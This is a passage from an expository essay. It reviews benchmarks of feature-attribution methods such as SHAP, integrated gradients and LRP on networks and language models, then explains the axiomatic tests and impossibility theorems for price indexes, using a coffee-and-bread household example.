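Methods that satisfy the axioms don't do better, because the axiom is about the trained network, while the planted truth is about the formula that produced the data. Katakam added random noise before assigning the labels, and the networks for the two harder datasets still fitted every training label. A network can only do that by memorising accidents of the training data, and the irrelevant features are a likely source of them. If the network did use those features, SHAP was right to give them credit, and a method that filtered them out was hiding something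 true about the model. Katakam leaves the cases that the network misclassified out of the scoring for a similar reason, but the same network produced the correct answers, so the concern applies to those too.

Katakam's planted true scores also have a smaller flaw. The label is whichever of three formulas gives the highest value, so a feature with the same weight in all three can't affect the label, but the scores would still give that feature credit.

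### Clues planted in a prompt

Language models allow a better test, in which the model can't reliably answer correctly without using the planted clue. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts containing examples of a rule. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double them. Only one example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model must then apply the rule to "i". An attribution method succeeds if it gives the decisive example one of the two highest scores. With ten examples, this would happen by chance 20% of the time.

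They tried this on six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 360 questions per task. They trained the models on the tasks, then kept only the questions that a model answered correctly. Apart from lucky guesses, the planted truth is therefore close to a truth about the model.

Deleting each example in turn and measuring the effect on the answer generally worked best. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because they designed the task to be unsolvable without the decisive example. The size of the plain gradient often did better than IG. No method worked reliably across tasks and models, and some often failed even when the model only had to look up a value given earlier in the prompt. Gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models.

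The comparison was not quite fair to IG. For deletion and the other gradient methods, Ye and colleagues scored how much each example raised the right answer relative to the answer under the rival rule. For IG, they scored only the effect on the right answer. They also used a baseline of zeros and the software's default settings. Other choices might have done better, but a user who doesn't know the truth can't tell which ones.

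Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, left IG out of their benchmark for this reason. They used 29,000 natural sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They treated the verb's subject as the right answer, and a method succeeded if the subject was among its two highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words).

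Three of their methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a variant called AttnLRP, and ALTI-Logit, split the model's output into shares as they pass it back through the network. The shares are meant to add up to the output, so these methods aim at a form of completeness, although LRP, as we saw, violates implementation invariance. The table gives the success rates for the smallest model in each family.

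| Method | Meant to add up? | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | Yes | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| LRP | Yes | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| ALTI-Logit | Yes | Not tested | 87% | 69% |
| Size of gradient | No | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | No | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random scores | No | 8% | 28% | 24% |

On GPT-2 and Llama, the three methods whose attributions are meant to add up did far better than the two whose attributions aren't. This is the best result for completeness in these experiments. But completeness can't be the whole explanation, since ALTI-Logit beat AttnLRP by 16 points on GPT-2 and lost to it by 19 on Llama. Arras and colleagues don't know why the order reversed. The three methods also have rules designed for the parts of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and these rules may matter more than completeness.

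Grammar determines the right attribution here, but a model might pick the right verb from some other clue in the sentence. An earlier benchmark also mislabeled some sentences because it marked the first subject, which isn't always the subject of the verb in question. Arras and colleagues report that correcting this raised one accuracy measure for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 from about 0.60 to 0.81.

Changing the scoring rule can also reverse the result. Another measure used by Arras and colleagues requires positive scores for tokens in the subject and no positive scores for any other token. On this measure, AttnLRP got 38% on Llama, while random scores got 50%. They conclude that the measure rests on a bad assumption about signs, which seems right, but they could only see this because they had other measures to compare it with.

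### Interventions inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, looked at features inside GPT-2 instead of words in its input. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. They trained a small classifier on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and used SHAP and IG to score each feature's contribution to the classifier's output. To measure the features' true effects, they changed 116 of them one at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

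With a nonlinear classifier, SHAP and IG did best, but the rank correlation between the size of their scores and the size of the effects was a weak 0.28 for both. The correlation was 0.20 for gradient times distance from the baseline, which was not statistically significant, and close to zero for a measure based on the classifier's weights alone. No method predicted the direction of the effects better than chance.

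With a linear classifier, SHAP and IG are identical. Both again failed to identify the direction of the effects, but the classifier's weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the effects. The failure may well be due to how Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores. For a linear classifier, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline average, and they averaged these signed scores over 2,000 reviews. The reviews came from the same collection as the baseline, so the differences nearly cancel, and the sign of the average depends largely on which reviews were sampled. Scores for individual reviews gave a little information about direction.

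They also edited sentences so they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, SHAP separated the features that had changed from the others fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, it scored 0.52. The baseline probably explains much of the difference. It represents an average review, in which most features are near zero, so a feature that falls to zero after a deletion is close to its baseline value and gets a small score.

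Another reason not to blame SHAP for everything that went wrong is that the scores explained the small classifier, while the interventions acted on GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this deliberately, because people who study these features want to know about the language model. But even scores perfectly faithful to the classifier would fail the test if the classifier and GPT-2 used the features differently.

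### Can a transformer behave like a sum?

As we saw, SHAP and IG work best when a model is a sum of one-feature functions. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers can't represent such sums over the words of a text, except in trivial cases.

The reason is that a transformer combines words by averaging. Its attention mechanism gives each word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a text consists of one word repeated, the average, and so the output, is the same however many copies there are. In an additive model, each new copy of "perfect" would raise the output by the same amount. The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which mark each word's place in the text. Real transformers have them and could in principle use them to count copies. But when Leemann and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on data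 that followed an additive rule, the outputs hardly changed with the number of copies.

They then calculated SHAP scores for these models. In the data, each "perfect" added 1.5 to the log-odds of a positive label. SHAP gave each one a score of roughly 1.5 for a simple fully connected network, but its scores for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

A correct account of the model would produce this result, even though it looks like a failure of SHAP. If the output is c for any number of copies and 0 for an empty text, completeness and symmetry give each of n copies a score of c/n, which falls as the text gets longer. The transformer had learned the wrong rule, and the scores reflected that, so they would mislead a scientist who hoped to recover the rule behind the data.

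They would also mislead anyone trying to predict the model's behaviour, because removing one of several copies leaves the output unchanged instead of changing it by c/n. Leemann and colleagues tested such predictions on real reviews by removing up to ten words and using the scores to predict the change in output. SHAP, LIME and LRP had broadly similar errors. Their own method, SLALOM, gives each word two numbers, one for its effect when it stands alone and one for its weight beside other words. It reduced the error by up to 70% compared with the next-best method. This improvement suggests that one number per word is too few for a transformer, whichever axioms the number satisfies.

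### Scoring rules that favour a method

When nobody knows the true scores, researchers usually delete the highest-scoring features and count a large drop in performance as a sign of faithfulness. In the suppressor example, removing x₂ makes the model's predictions worse, so a method that gives x₂ a high score passes this test. Haufe and colleagues see this as a flaw in the measure. The method should pass if the question is about the model, but passing can't then support a claim about which features are linked to the target.

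A variant called ROAR replaces the top features with their averages and trains a new model on the altered data, so the inputs are familiar to the model being tested. But this tests the new model rather than the original. If two features are copies of each other, removing the one the original model used has no effect, because the new model can use the other. When Katakam applied ROAR to data on incomes and credit-card defaults, the five methods scored about 0.4, and the best and worst differed by less than 0.01 on each dataset. IG came first on incomes and fourth on defaults.

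An older check doesn't require a known right answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and seeing whether the attribution changed. If it doesn't, the attribution can't reflect what the network learned. The check was useful because many attribution maps look like the output of a simple edge detector, which needs no network. Haufe and colleagues now list it as one of many variations on faithfulness measures. Passing the check doesn't show that a method is good, since a program that used the network's weights to generate meaningless random numbers would also pass.

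Insertion reverses the deletion test by adding the highest-scoring words first and checking how quickly the model's original output returns. Leemann and colleagues ran it on film reviews, with results averaged over three transformers. Lower numbers are better:

| Method | Insertion score |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.032 |
| SLALOM (best version) | 0.032 |
| LRP | 0.041 |
| LIME | 0.094 |
| IG | 0.502 |
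| Gradient | 0.537 |

This is SHAP's strongest result, but the test favors SHAP because both run the model on reviews with words missing. SHAP calculated its scores from 5,000 such versions of each review. LRP did nearly as well without using any altered reviews, so the overlap doesn't fully explain SHAP's success. Still, because of the overlap, the ranking might not hold for a different kind of change, just as the gradient's advantage in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiment might not hold for large changes.

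IG and SHAP both satisfy completeness, dummy and linearity, yet IG's score is about sixteen times worse than SHAP's and close to that of the plain gradient, which doesn't satisfy completeness. The shared axioms can't explain the gap between IG and SHAP. A likelier explanation is that the two methods run the model on different inputs. SHAP uses texts with words missing, while IG uses points on a line between the baseline and the review, most of which don't correspond to any text.

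## Why can no price index pass every test?

With one good, a price index is the new price divided by the old one. Combining several price changes into one number is harder, even with two goods. Suppose a household buys only coffee and bread. Last year each cost a dollar a pound, and the household bought 10 pounds of each. This year coffee costs two dollars a pound, bread still costs one, and the household buys 6 pounds of coffee and 10 pounds of bread. One price has doubled and the other hasn't changed, so the index should lie between 1 and 2.

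The oldest way to find the number is to price a fixed basket of goods in both periods. In 1707 William Fleetwood compared the cost of living for Oxford students in 1460 and in his own time by pricing 5 quarters of wheat, 4 hogsheads of beer and 6 yards of cloth (Diewert 1993, *The Early History of Price Index Research*). But our household has two baskets. The old one cost 20 dollars last year and would cost 30 now, a ratio of 1.5. The new one would have cost 16 dollars last year and costs 22 now, a ratio of 1.375. In 1871 Étienne Laspeyres proposed using the old basket, and in 1874 Hermann Paasche proposed using the new one.

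Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, call these two indexes "equally plausible" and suggest a symmetric average of them for anyone who needs one figure. Several averages are symmetric. Below, p⁰ and q⁰ are last year's prices and quantities, p¹ and q¹ are this year's, and p·q is the cost of basket q at prices p.

| Index | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
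| Laspeyres | p¹·q⁰ / p⁰·q⁰ | 30/20 = 1.5 |
| Paasche | p¹·q¹ / p⁰·q¹ | 22/16 = 1.375 |
| Fisher | Geometric mean of Laspeyres and Paasche | 1.4361 |
| Walsh | Cost change of a basket holding the geometric mean of the two quantities of each good | 1.4365 |
| Törnqvist | Geometric mean of the price ratios, weighted by average spending shares | 1.4367 |
| Jevons | Geometric mean of the price ratios, equally weighted | 1.4142 |

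The Törnqvist index weights coffee by its average share of the household's spending, which was 50% last year and 54.5% this year. The weight is therefore about 52.3%, and the index is 2 to the power 0.523. The economist Henri Theil justified these weights with a thought experiment in which someone picks a dollar of last year's spending at random and notes the logarithm of the price ratio of whatever it bought, then does the same with a dollar of this year's spending. The average of the two expected results is the logarithm of the Törnqvist index.

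### How the choice of formula became a contest

Early tests were often meant to discredit someone else's formula. Laspeyres proposed what is now the identity test to discredit an index by Moritz Drobisch, which compared the average price paid per unit in the two periods. Suppose coffee costs two dollars a pound and bread one in both years, but a household switches from 6 pounds of coffee and 10 of bread to 10 of coffee and 6 of bread. The average price per pound rises by 18%, although neither price has changed.

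In 1896 the Dutch economist Nicolaas Pierson pointed out that many formulas also give inconsistent answers when the two periods are swapped. The Laspeyres index from last year to this year is 1.5. In the other direction, it is the cost of this year's basket at last year's prices divided by its cost at this year's prices, which is 16/22, or 0.727. Consistent results would multiply to 1, but these multiply to about 1.09. For the Paasche index, the product is about 0.92. According to Diewert's *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory* (2021), this failure so upset Pierson that he proposed abandoning index numbers altogether.

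Correa Moylan Walsh made the first systematic study of such tests in 1901, but Irving Fisher, an economist at Yale, made them central to the subject. Fisher at first objected to Walsh's approach, complaining in a 1902 review that Walsh wanted a single method regardless of what an index was for, as Cruz e Silva and Almeida recount in *The Making of Index Numbers in the Early 1920s*. By 1911, when he published *The Purchasing Power of Money*, Fisher largely agreed with Walsh. At a meeting of the American Statistical Association in December 1920 he argued that one formula was best for all purposes, and he defended it in his 1922 book, *The Making of Index Numbers*. Balk (2008), in *Axioms, Tests, and Indices*, regards that book as the culmination of a long effort to separate good formulas from bad ones.

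Fisher gave most weight to two "supreme tests", time reversal and factor reversal. Few formulas passed both, and he chose the simplest, the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes. It is now called the Fisher index, though Arthur Bowley had suggested it in 1899. It passes time reversal because swapping the two periods turns each of the two indexes into the reciprocal of the other, so the forward and backward values multiply to 1. The ordinary average of Laspeyres and Paasche fails the test, since it gives 1.4375 forwards and 0.6970 backwards, with a product of 1.002.

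Fisher also had a method, which Diewert traces to Walsh, for repairing a formula that fails time reversal. It divides the forward index by the backward one and takes the square root. For Laspeyres that is the square root of 1.5 ÷ 0.727, or 1.4361, which is the Fisher index again. The method works for any formula with positive values, even a bad one, so passing the time reversal test is by itself weak evidence that a formula is good.

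### The main tests

A test must hold for all positive prices and quantities, as an attribution axiom must hold for all models and inputs. These are the tests that matter most below:

| Test | Requirement | First proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | If no price changes, the index is 1, whatever happens to quantities | 1871 |
| Proportionality | Multiplying all the new prices by λ multiplies the index by λ | 1901 |
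| Fixed basket | If quantities stay at q, the index is p¹·q / p⁰·q | In use by 1780 |
| Units (commensurability) | Pricing coffee by the ounce instead of the pound changes nothing | 1863 |
| Time reversal | Swapping the two periods turns the index into its reciprocal | 1896 |
| Quantity reversal | Swapping the quantities but not the prices leaves the price index unchanged | 1978 |
| Price reversal | Swapping the prices but not the quantities leaves the matching quantity index unchanged | 1992 |
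| Factor reversal | The formula, with prices and quantities trading places, gives a quantity index, and the two indexes multiply to the change in spending | 1921 |
| Monotonicity | The index rises if a new price rises and falls if an old price rises | 1976 |
| Circularity | The index from period 0 to 2 equals the index from 0 to 1 times the index from 1 to 2 | 1890 |

Two of these tests refer to a quantity index, which measures how much more or less the household bought. The household's spending rose from 20 to 22 dollars, a ratio of 1.1. If prices rose by a factor P, the natural measure of the change in quantities is 1.1/P. Frisch (1930), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Regarding the Form of an Index Number*, describes the product test, which requires the price and quantity indexes to multiply to the spending ratio. He points out that this test does not restrict the price index,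 since we can always define the quantity index as the spending ratio divided by the price index.

Factor reversal is stricter, because the remainder must come from the same formula. With prices and quantities swapped, the Laspeyres formula gives 16/20 = 0.8, and 1.5 × 0.8 is 1.2 when it should be 1.1. The Fisher formula passes, because it gives 0.7659 and 1.4361 × 0.7659 is 1.1. The Törnqvist index fails, as Laspeyres does, but in this example its product is too small by only about six parts in a million.

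The Törnqvist index fails even a test that seems obvious. If the household had kept buying 10 pounds of each good, the cost of its basket would have risen from 20 to 30 dollars, so the index should be 1.5, but the Törnqvist index would be 1.498.

The Törnqvist index can also fall when a price rises. Suppose coffee and bread both start at a dollar a pound, and a household buys 10 pounds of coffee and 90 of bread. The next year coffee still costs a dollar, bread costs ten, and the household buys 30 pounds of coffee and 7 of bread. The index is 6.31. If coffee had risen to $1.50 that year, with the same quantities bought, the index would be only 6.27. Coffee would take a larger share of spending and so get more weight, but its price would still have risen far less than the price of bread. Only very unequal price changes produce this effect, but the index still fails the test, which must hold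 for all prices.

### Four tests leave only the Fisher index

Fisher never proved that his formula was the only one that passed his tests. Diewert proves in three lines that it is the only one that satisfies positivity (the index is always greater than zero) and the time, quantity and price reversal tests.

Write P(p⁰, p¹, q⁰, q¹) for an unknown index that passes all four. Price reversal says that the spending ratio divided by the price index must not change when the prices trade places:

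(p¹·q¹ / p⁰·q⁰) ÷ P(p⁰, p¹, q⁰, q¹) = (p⁰·q¹ / p¹·q⁰) ÷ P(p¹, p⁰, q⁰, q¹).

Collect the two indexes on one side and the four costs on the other:

P(p⁰, p¹, q⁰, q¹) ÷ P(p¹, p⁰, q⁰, q¹) = (p¹·q⁰ / p⁰·q⁰) × (p¹·q¹ / p⁰·q¹).

The right-hand side is Laspeyres times Paasche. On the left, we can swap the quantities in the second index by quantity reversal, which makes it P(p¹, p⁰, q¹, q⁰). This is the first index with the two periods exchanged, so it is the reciprocal of the first by time reversal. Dividing by it gives the square of P(p⁰, p¹, q⁰, q¹). Since the index must be positive, it is the positive square root of Laspeyres times Paasche. For the household, this is √(1.5 × 1.375) = √2.0625 ≈ 1.4361.

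Funke and Voeller proved in 1978 that factor reversal can replace price reversal in this theorem. The two lists of tests lead to the same formula, but they share three of their four tests, which makes the agreement less reassuring. One of the shared tests, quantity reversal, isn't obviously desirable. It requires that the index would be the same if the household had bought its reduced ration of coffee when coffee was cheap and its full 10 pounds when coffee was expensive. Diewert calls the quantity and price reversal tests "more controversial" because economists usually assume that people choose quantities in response to prices.

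He also checked five indexes against a list of 20 tests. The list includes most of the tests above. It also includes mean value tests, which require an index to lie between the smallest and largest individual changes, and a bounding test, which requires it to lie between the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes.

| Index | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 20 | None |
| Laspeyres | 17 | Time, quantity and price reversal |
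| Paasche | 17 | Time, quantity and price reversal |
| Walsh | 16 | Price reversal, bounding, two monotonicity tests |
| Törnqvist | 11 | Fixed basket, quantity and price reversal, mean value for quantities, bounding, four monotonicity tests |

The number of tests passed is a poor way to rank the indexes below first place. Laspeyres passes one more test than Walsh, but it fails time reversal, which Walsh passes, and Diewert considers that failure a "severe limitation". The Törnqvist index fails four tests for what is arguably one fault, because the list has separate monotonicity tests for old prices, new prices, old quantities and new quantities.

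A count of failures also doesn't measure their size. The Törnqvist index comes last, but for our household it differs from the Fisher index by 0.0005, while the Laspeyres index differs by 0.064. Diewert notes that the Törnqvist index passes all 20 tests to a good approximation on data with fairly smooth trends. Another of his lists of tests singles out the Törnqvist index instead.

### A third year

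Circularity isn't on the list of 20, and the Fisher index fails it. Suppose that in a third year coffee falls back to a dollar. The household has run down its stock and now buys 14 pounds of coffee, with 10 of bread as usual. Every price is what it was in the first year, so all these indexes give 1 when we compare the third year directly with the first, but multiplying the index from the first year to the second by the index from the second to the third gives a different number.

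| Index | First year to second | Second to third | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 1.500 | 0.727 | 1.091 |
| Paasche | 1.375 | 0.632 | 0.868 |
| Fisher | 1.436 | 0.678 | 0.973 |
| Törnqvist | 1.437 | 0.676 | 0.972 |
| Jevons | 1.414 | 0.707 | 1 |

A statistical office that linked the Fisher index year by year would report that prices fell 2.7% over the two years. Diewert and Shimizu identify this chain drift as one of the main problems for consumer price indexes, because sales and seasons make prices and purchases fluctuate in this way.

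The direction of the drift in the table is typical. Ragnar Frisch, the economist who had defined the product test, explained it for the plain average of price ratios. Goods whose prices rise less than average in one period tend to catch up in the next, which pushes the linked index up. Frisch (1936), in his *Annual Survey of General Economic Theory*, adds that Laspeyres drifts upwards and Paasche downwards for similar reasons, and that even the Fisher index drifts downwards somewhat.

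The failure shrinks quickly as the changes get smaller. If coffee rises by only 10% before falling back, and the household buys 9 and then 11 pounds of it, the linked Fisher index ends at 0.9989. Francis Edgeworth showed in 1923 that the Laspeyres and Fisher indexes satisfy circularity to the first order, meaning that the error involves only squares and products of the changes in prices and quantities. Diewert thinks this helps explain why Fisher found that his index nearly passed the test on real data.

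### What circularity costs

Some indexes pass the circularity test exactly, but only by giving up another property. If an index is circular, then for any reference year, the index from year 1 to year 2 must equal the index from the reference year to year 2 divided by the index from the reference year to year 1. So each year has its own price level, computed from that year's prices and quantities, and the index is the ratio of two levels. Frisch proved in 1930 that circularity requires this form.

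Now add the identity test. Two years with the same prices but different quantities must have an index of 1, and so the same level. The quantities therefore have no effect on the level at all. **An index that passes both tests can't use any information about what people bought in the years it compares.**

The units test narrows the choice further. Pricing coffee by the ounce instead of the pound divides its price by 16 in both years. The index stays the same only if both years' levels change by the same factor, whatever the prices are. If the level is also a continuous function of prices, it must be a product of powers, such as (price of coffee)ᵃ × (price of bread)ᵇ. Proportionality then requires the exponents to sum to 1, and monotonicity requires each to be positive.

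Only a geometric mean of the price ratios with constant weights remains. Diewert states this as a theorem and traces the formula to the Russian economists Konüs and Byushgens in 1926. *Motivating the Jevons and Laspeyres indices* credits Balk with a version from 1995 and notes that constant weights exclude the Törnqvist index, whose weights change with spending.

With equal weights this is the Jevons index, which gives 1.414 for our household and would still give 1.414 if coffee were 1% of its spending. Fixed weights do little harm if spending shares barely move, but if prices and shares both have strong trends, the weights will be wrong for much of the period. In 1922 Fisher guessed that only constant weights could pass the circular test exactly. He thought constant weights were wrong in principle, because comparing 1913 with 1914 requires different weights from comparing 1913 with 1915,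 so he gave up circularity.

An office can apparently get around the theorem by choosing a basket in advance, say 10 pounds of each good, and pricing it every year. This is the Lowe index, named after Joseph Lowe, who worked out the idea in detail in 1823. For the three years above, it gives 1.5 and then 20/30, which multiply to exactly 1. It avoids the theorem because the basket comes from outside the two years under comparison, and a change of units converts the basket along with the prices. Diewert shows that it passes circularity and the 12 of his 20 tests that he carries over to this setting. But the basket goes out of date, and Frisch thought it "absurd" to assume constant quantities when comparing different countries or distant years.

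### Three tests, of which any two are compatible

The identity, fixed basket and circularity tests are enough to show the conflict. We already know that an index that passes identity and circularity can depend only on prices. Suppose coffee rises from $1 to $2 a pound while bread stays at $1 a pound. If a household buys 10 pounds of each in both years, the fixed basket test requires an index of 30/20 = 1.5. If it buys 1 pound of coffee and 19 of bread in both years, the test requires 21/20 = 1.05. The prices are the same in both cases, so an index that depends only on prices can't equal both 1.5 and 1.05.

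Drop any one of the three and the other two are easy to satisfy:

| Formula | Identity | Fixed basket | Circularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Jevons | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Change in total spending, p¹·q¹ / p⁰·q⁰ | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The last formula is useless as a price index because it rises whenever people buy more, but it shows that the fixed basket and circularity tests don't contradict each other.

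*An impossibility result* states Balk's closely related theorem of 1995 as a conflict between identity, circularity and the product test. The product test in Frisch's sense rules out no price index, so the conflict arises only if the quantity index has to meet a requirement of its own. The obvious requirement is that it equal 1 when quantities don't change. The price index must then account for all of the change in spending, which is the fixed basket test again. For a household that bought 10 pounds of each good in both years, the Jevons index gives a 41% rise in prices. Spending rose by 50%, so the quantity index shows a 6% rise even though the quantities didn't change. An office that needs to link many years together and also divide national spending into prices and quantities will run into this problem.

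### No separate levels of prices and quantities

Comparing two periods is a fallback. It would be simpler to give each year a price level c(p), computed from its prices, and a quantity level f(q), computed from its quantities, whose product is total spending. The German mathematician Wolfgang Eichhorn proved that no positive functions c and f can do this for all prices and quantities if there is more than one good.

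Diewert gives a short proof. If every price is 1, spending is the sum of the quantities and c is some constant, so f(q) must be proportional to the sum of the quantities. By the same reasoning with every quantity equal to 1, c(p) must be proportional to the sum of the prices. With two goods the product has to be

c(p) × f(q) = (p₁ + p₂) × (q₁ + q₂) / 2,

where the 2 makes the formula correct when all prices and quantities are 1. For the household's first year this gives 2 × 20 / 2 = 20 dollars, which is right. For the second it gives 3 × 16 / 2 = 24 dollars, but the household spent 22.

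This also rules out a circular index that passes both identity and factor reversal. Circularity and identity make the price index a ratio of price levels. Factor reversal then makes the quantity index a ratio of quantity levels with the same formula, and the price level times the quantity level would have to equal spending, up to a constant factor.

The proof assumes that prices and quantities can vary independently. If people instead choose quantities to suit their tastes at the prices they face, many combinations never occur, and suitable levels can exist. Frisch and Abraham Wald studied this case in the 1930s. Wald derived a formula that is exact for a consumer with quadratic preferences, but using it requires knowing how purchases respond to income. If people spend extra income in the same proportions as before, his formula reduces to the Fisher index.

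### From Frisch to Eichhorn

Frisch's 1930 paper contains an earlier impossibility theorem based on a different test, determinateness. This test says that the index must not become zero, infinite or undefined because a single price or quantity falls to zero. Frisch proved that no index can pass it together with the units test and circularity. An index that passes the last two must be a geometric mean of price ratios with constant weights, multiplied by a factor that depends only on how much people spend on each good. If coffee becomes free, the geometric mean falls to zero. The other factor could grow without limit to compensate, but then the index would become infinite when coffee has an ordinary price and people stop buying it.

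He also found the only formula that passes the units, circularity and factor reversal tests. It multiplies the spending ratio by the geometric mean of the price ratios, divides by the geometric mean of the quantity ratios, and takes the square root. If both goods stay at a dollar and the household cuts its coffee from 10 pounds to 6, the index with equal weights is 1.016. It shows prices rising when neither has changed, the fault Laspeyres had found in Drobisch's index. The index still passes Frisch's identity test, which requires only that a year compared with itself give 1.

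These proofs assumed that the index has derivatives, so they did not rule out a less smooth formula that passes every test. Swamy (1965), in *Consistency of Fisher's Tests*, argued that index theory still lacked a consistent set of rules for choosing a formula, and that at least two standard rules also conflicted with economic theory. Eichhorn (1976), in *Fisher's Tests Revisited*, ruled out the less smooth formulas too. He weakened Fisher's tests considerably and assumed neither derivatives nor continuity, but the full set of tests was still inconsistent, although every smaller selection from it was consistent. Eichhorn and Voeller, in *Theory of the Price Index*, a book from the same year, discuss the inconsistency at length and give a general solution to the problem of which combinations of tests are consistent.

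Eichhorn's result means that dropping any one test in his system makes it possible to pass the rest, so there is no mathematical reason to drop one rather than another. Fisher was willing to give up circularity. Frisch felt "a great repugnance" towards any index that fails determinateness, and said he would rather drop the units test.

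## Who decides which tests a price index must pass?

Given Eichhorn's result, whoever draws up the list of tests must choose which one to drop, and index theorists have drawn up different lists. Diewert has one list of 20 tests that only the Fisher index passes, and another of 17 that only the Törnqvist index passes when there are more than two goods.

### A second list with a different winner

In the first list of tests, an index depends on prices and quantities, while in the second it depends on prices and how much people spend on each good.

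Most of the 17 tests resemble tests on the first list, but an index can fail a test on one list and pass the similar test on the other. The first list's monotonicity test assumes that the household buys the same number of pounds of coffee when the price rises, and the Törnqvist index can then fall, as we saw. The second list's version assumes that the household spends the same number of dollars on coffee, so the weights don't change and the Törnqvist index rises whenever a new price does.

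The Fisher index fails two of the 17 tests. One requires the index to stay the same when we swap the two years' spending figures. For our household, which bought less coffee when its price doubled, this swap changes the index from 1.4361 to 1.4355. The other test is a mild form of circularity that keeps the spending weights fixed.

Both the Törnqvist index and a formula of Walsh's pass the first 15 tests on the list. Walsh weighted each price ratio by the geometric mean of the good's two spending shares, where Törnqvist uses the ordinary average. To exclude Walsh's formula, Diewert adds a test for the case where only coffee's price has changed. The index may then depend on coffee's spending shares but not on those of other goods. Walsh's formula fails because its weights have to be rescaled to add up to 1, which brings in the other goods' shares. It seems unlikely that anyone holds Diewert's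 added requirement as a deep conviction about prices.

On balance, Diewert prefers the Fisher index for two reasons. The best price index and the best quantity index under the second list don't generally multiply to the change in spending, and the Törnqvist index goes to zero if a single price does. But he adds that "opinions can differ" about which axioms are appropriate.

### Optional tests

Researchers disagree even about tests that Fisher thought supreme. The argument for the factor reversal test is that a good formula for prices should also be a good formula for quantities, so the two results should multiply to the change in spending. Diewert accepts the first half of this argument but not the second. Two good approximations don't have to multiply to exactly the change in spending. He also reports that many researchers have objected to the test.

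Diewert calls even the identity test somewhat controversial, because it requires an index of 1 when prices are the same in both periods, whether or not quantities change. Nobody disputes the weaker version, which applies only when quantities are also the same.

Eichhorn and Voeller considered only four conditions indisputable: monotonicity, proportionality to the new prices, identity, and giving the same result whether all prices are in pounds or pence. They thought an index need not satisfy time reversal or circularity. Balk surveyed the axiomatic literature in 1995 and found the case for Fisher's index inconclusive.

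### The cost of living as a target

One way to settle the question is to state what a price index should measure, then choose the formula that measures it. Most economists want it to measure the change in the cost of a given standard of living. If the same standard of living cost a household 20 dollars last year and costs 28 dollars this year, the index should be 1.4.

The answer depends on how readily people substitute one good for another. The household bought 10 pounds each of coffee and bread at a dollar a pound, and then coffee rose to two dollars. If the household insists on a pound of bread with every pound of coffee, it now needs 30 dollars to be as well off as before, so the Laspeyres index of 1.5 is right. If it always spends half its money on each, it needs only 28.28 dollars, enough for 7.07 pounds of coffee and 14.14 of bread, so the right index is 1.414.

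An index is "exact" for a model of consumer behaviour if it equals the true change in cost whenever people behave as the model describes. What the household actually did, buying 6 pounds of coffee and 10 of bread, fits neither of these models, but it fits another. Suppose the cheapest way to get one unit of living standard costs

c(p) = √(p₁² + 14p₁p₂ + p₂²),

where p₁ is the price of coffee and p₂ the price of bread. A household that minimises its costs will then buy coffee and bread in the ratio p₁ + 7p₂ to 7p₁ + p₂. That is 8 to 8 when both prices are a dollar, and 9 to 15, or 6 to 10, when coffee costs two. The cost of a unit rises from 4 to √33, a ratio of 1.4361, which is the Fisher index.

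This is no coincidence. Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, gives the general argument for costs of the form c(p) = √B(p, p), where B(p, r) is the sum of bᵢⱼpᵢrⱼ over all pairs of goods and bᵢⱼ = bⱼᵢ. He writes about firms buying inputs, but the algebra is the same for households. If buyers minimise costs, then

Laspeyres = B(p⁰, p¹) / B(p⁰, p⁰) and Paasche = B(p¹, p¹) / B(p⁰, p¹).

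Multiplying them cancels B(p⁰, p¹), and the square root of what remains is c(p¹)/c(p⁰), the true change in cost. Functions of this form can closely approximate any smooth cost function of the same general kind near a chosen point, so the result covers a wide range of tastes. But the Törnqvist index is exact for another equally flexible family, so the economic approach gives good reasons for both formulas and no basis for choosing between them.

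### What the assumption of cost-minimising buyers does

Eichhorn proved that no price level multiplied by a quantity level can equal spending for all prices and quantities. In the coffee model, however, the product does equal the household's spending in both years. The price level is 4 in the first year and √33 in the second, and the quantity level, which is the household's living standard, is 5 units in the first year and 3.83 in the second. Spending is therefore 4 × 5 = 20 dollars in the first year and √33 × 3.83 = 22 dollars in the second.

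This is consistent with Eichhorn's theorem because the economic model excludes most combinations of prices and quantities. If the household had bought 10 pounds of coffee and 6 of bread in the second year, it would have spent 26 dollars on a standard of living it could have had for 22. The two levels would still multiply to 22, not to the 26 dollars spent. Eichhorn's theorem covers this case, so the levels fail, but an economist would say that no household makes such a purchase.

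Quantity reversal conflicts with the same assumption, because swapping the two years' quantities gives purchases that no household with steady tastes of this kind would make. The Fisher index still passes the test, so the conflict is with the proof that singled it out, which used quantity reversal as one of its four tests.

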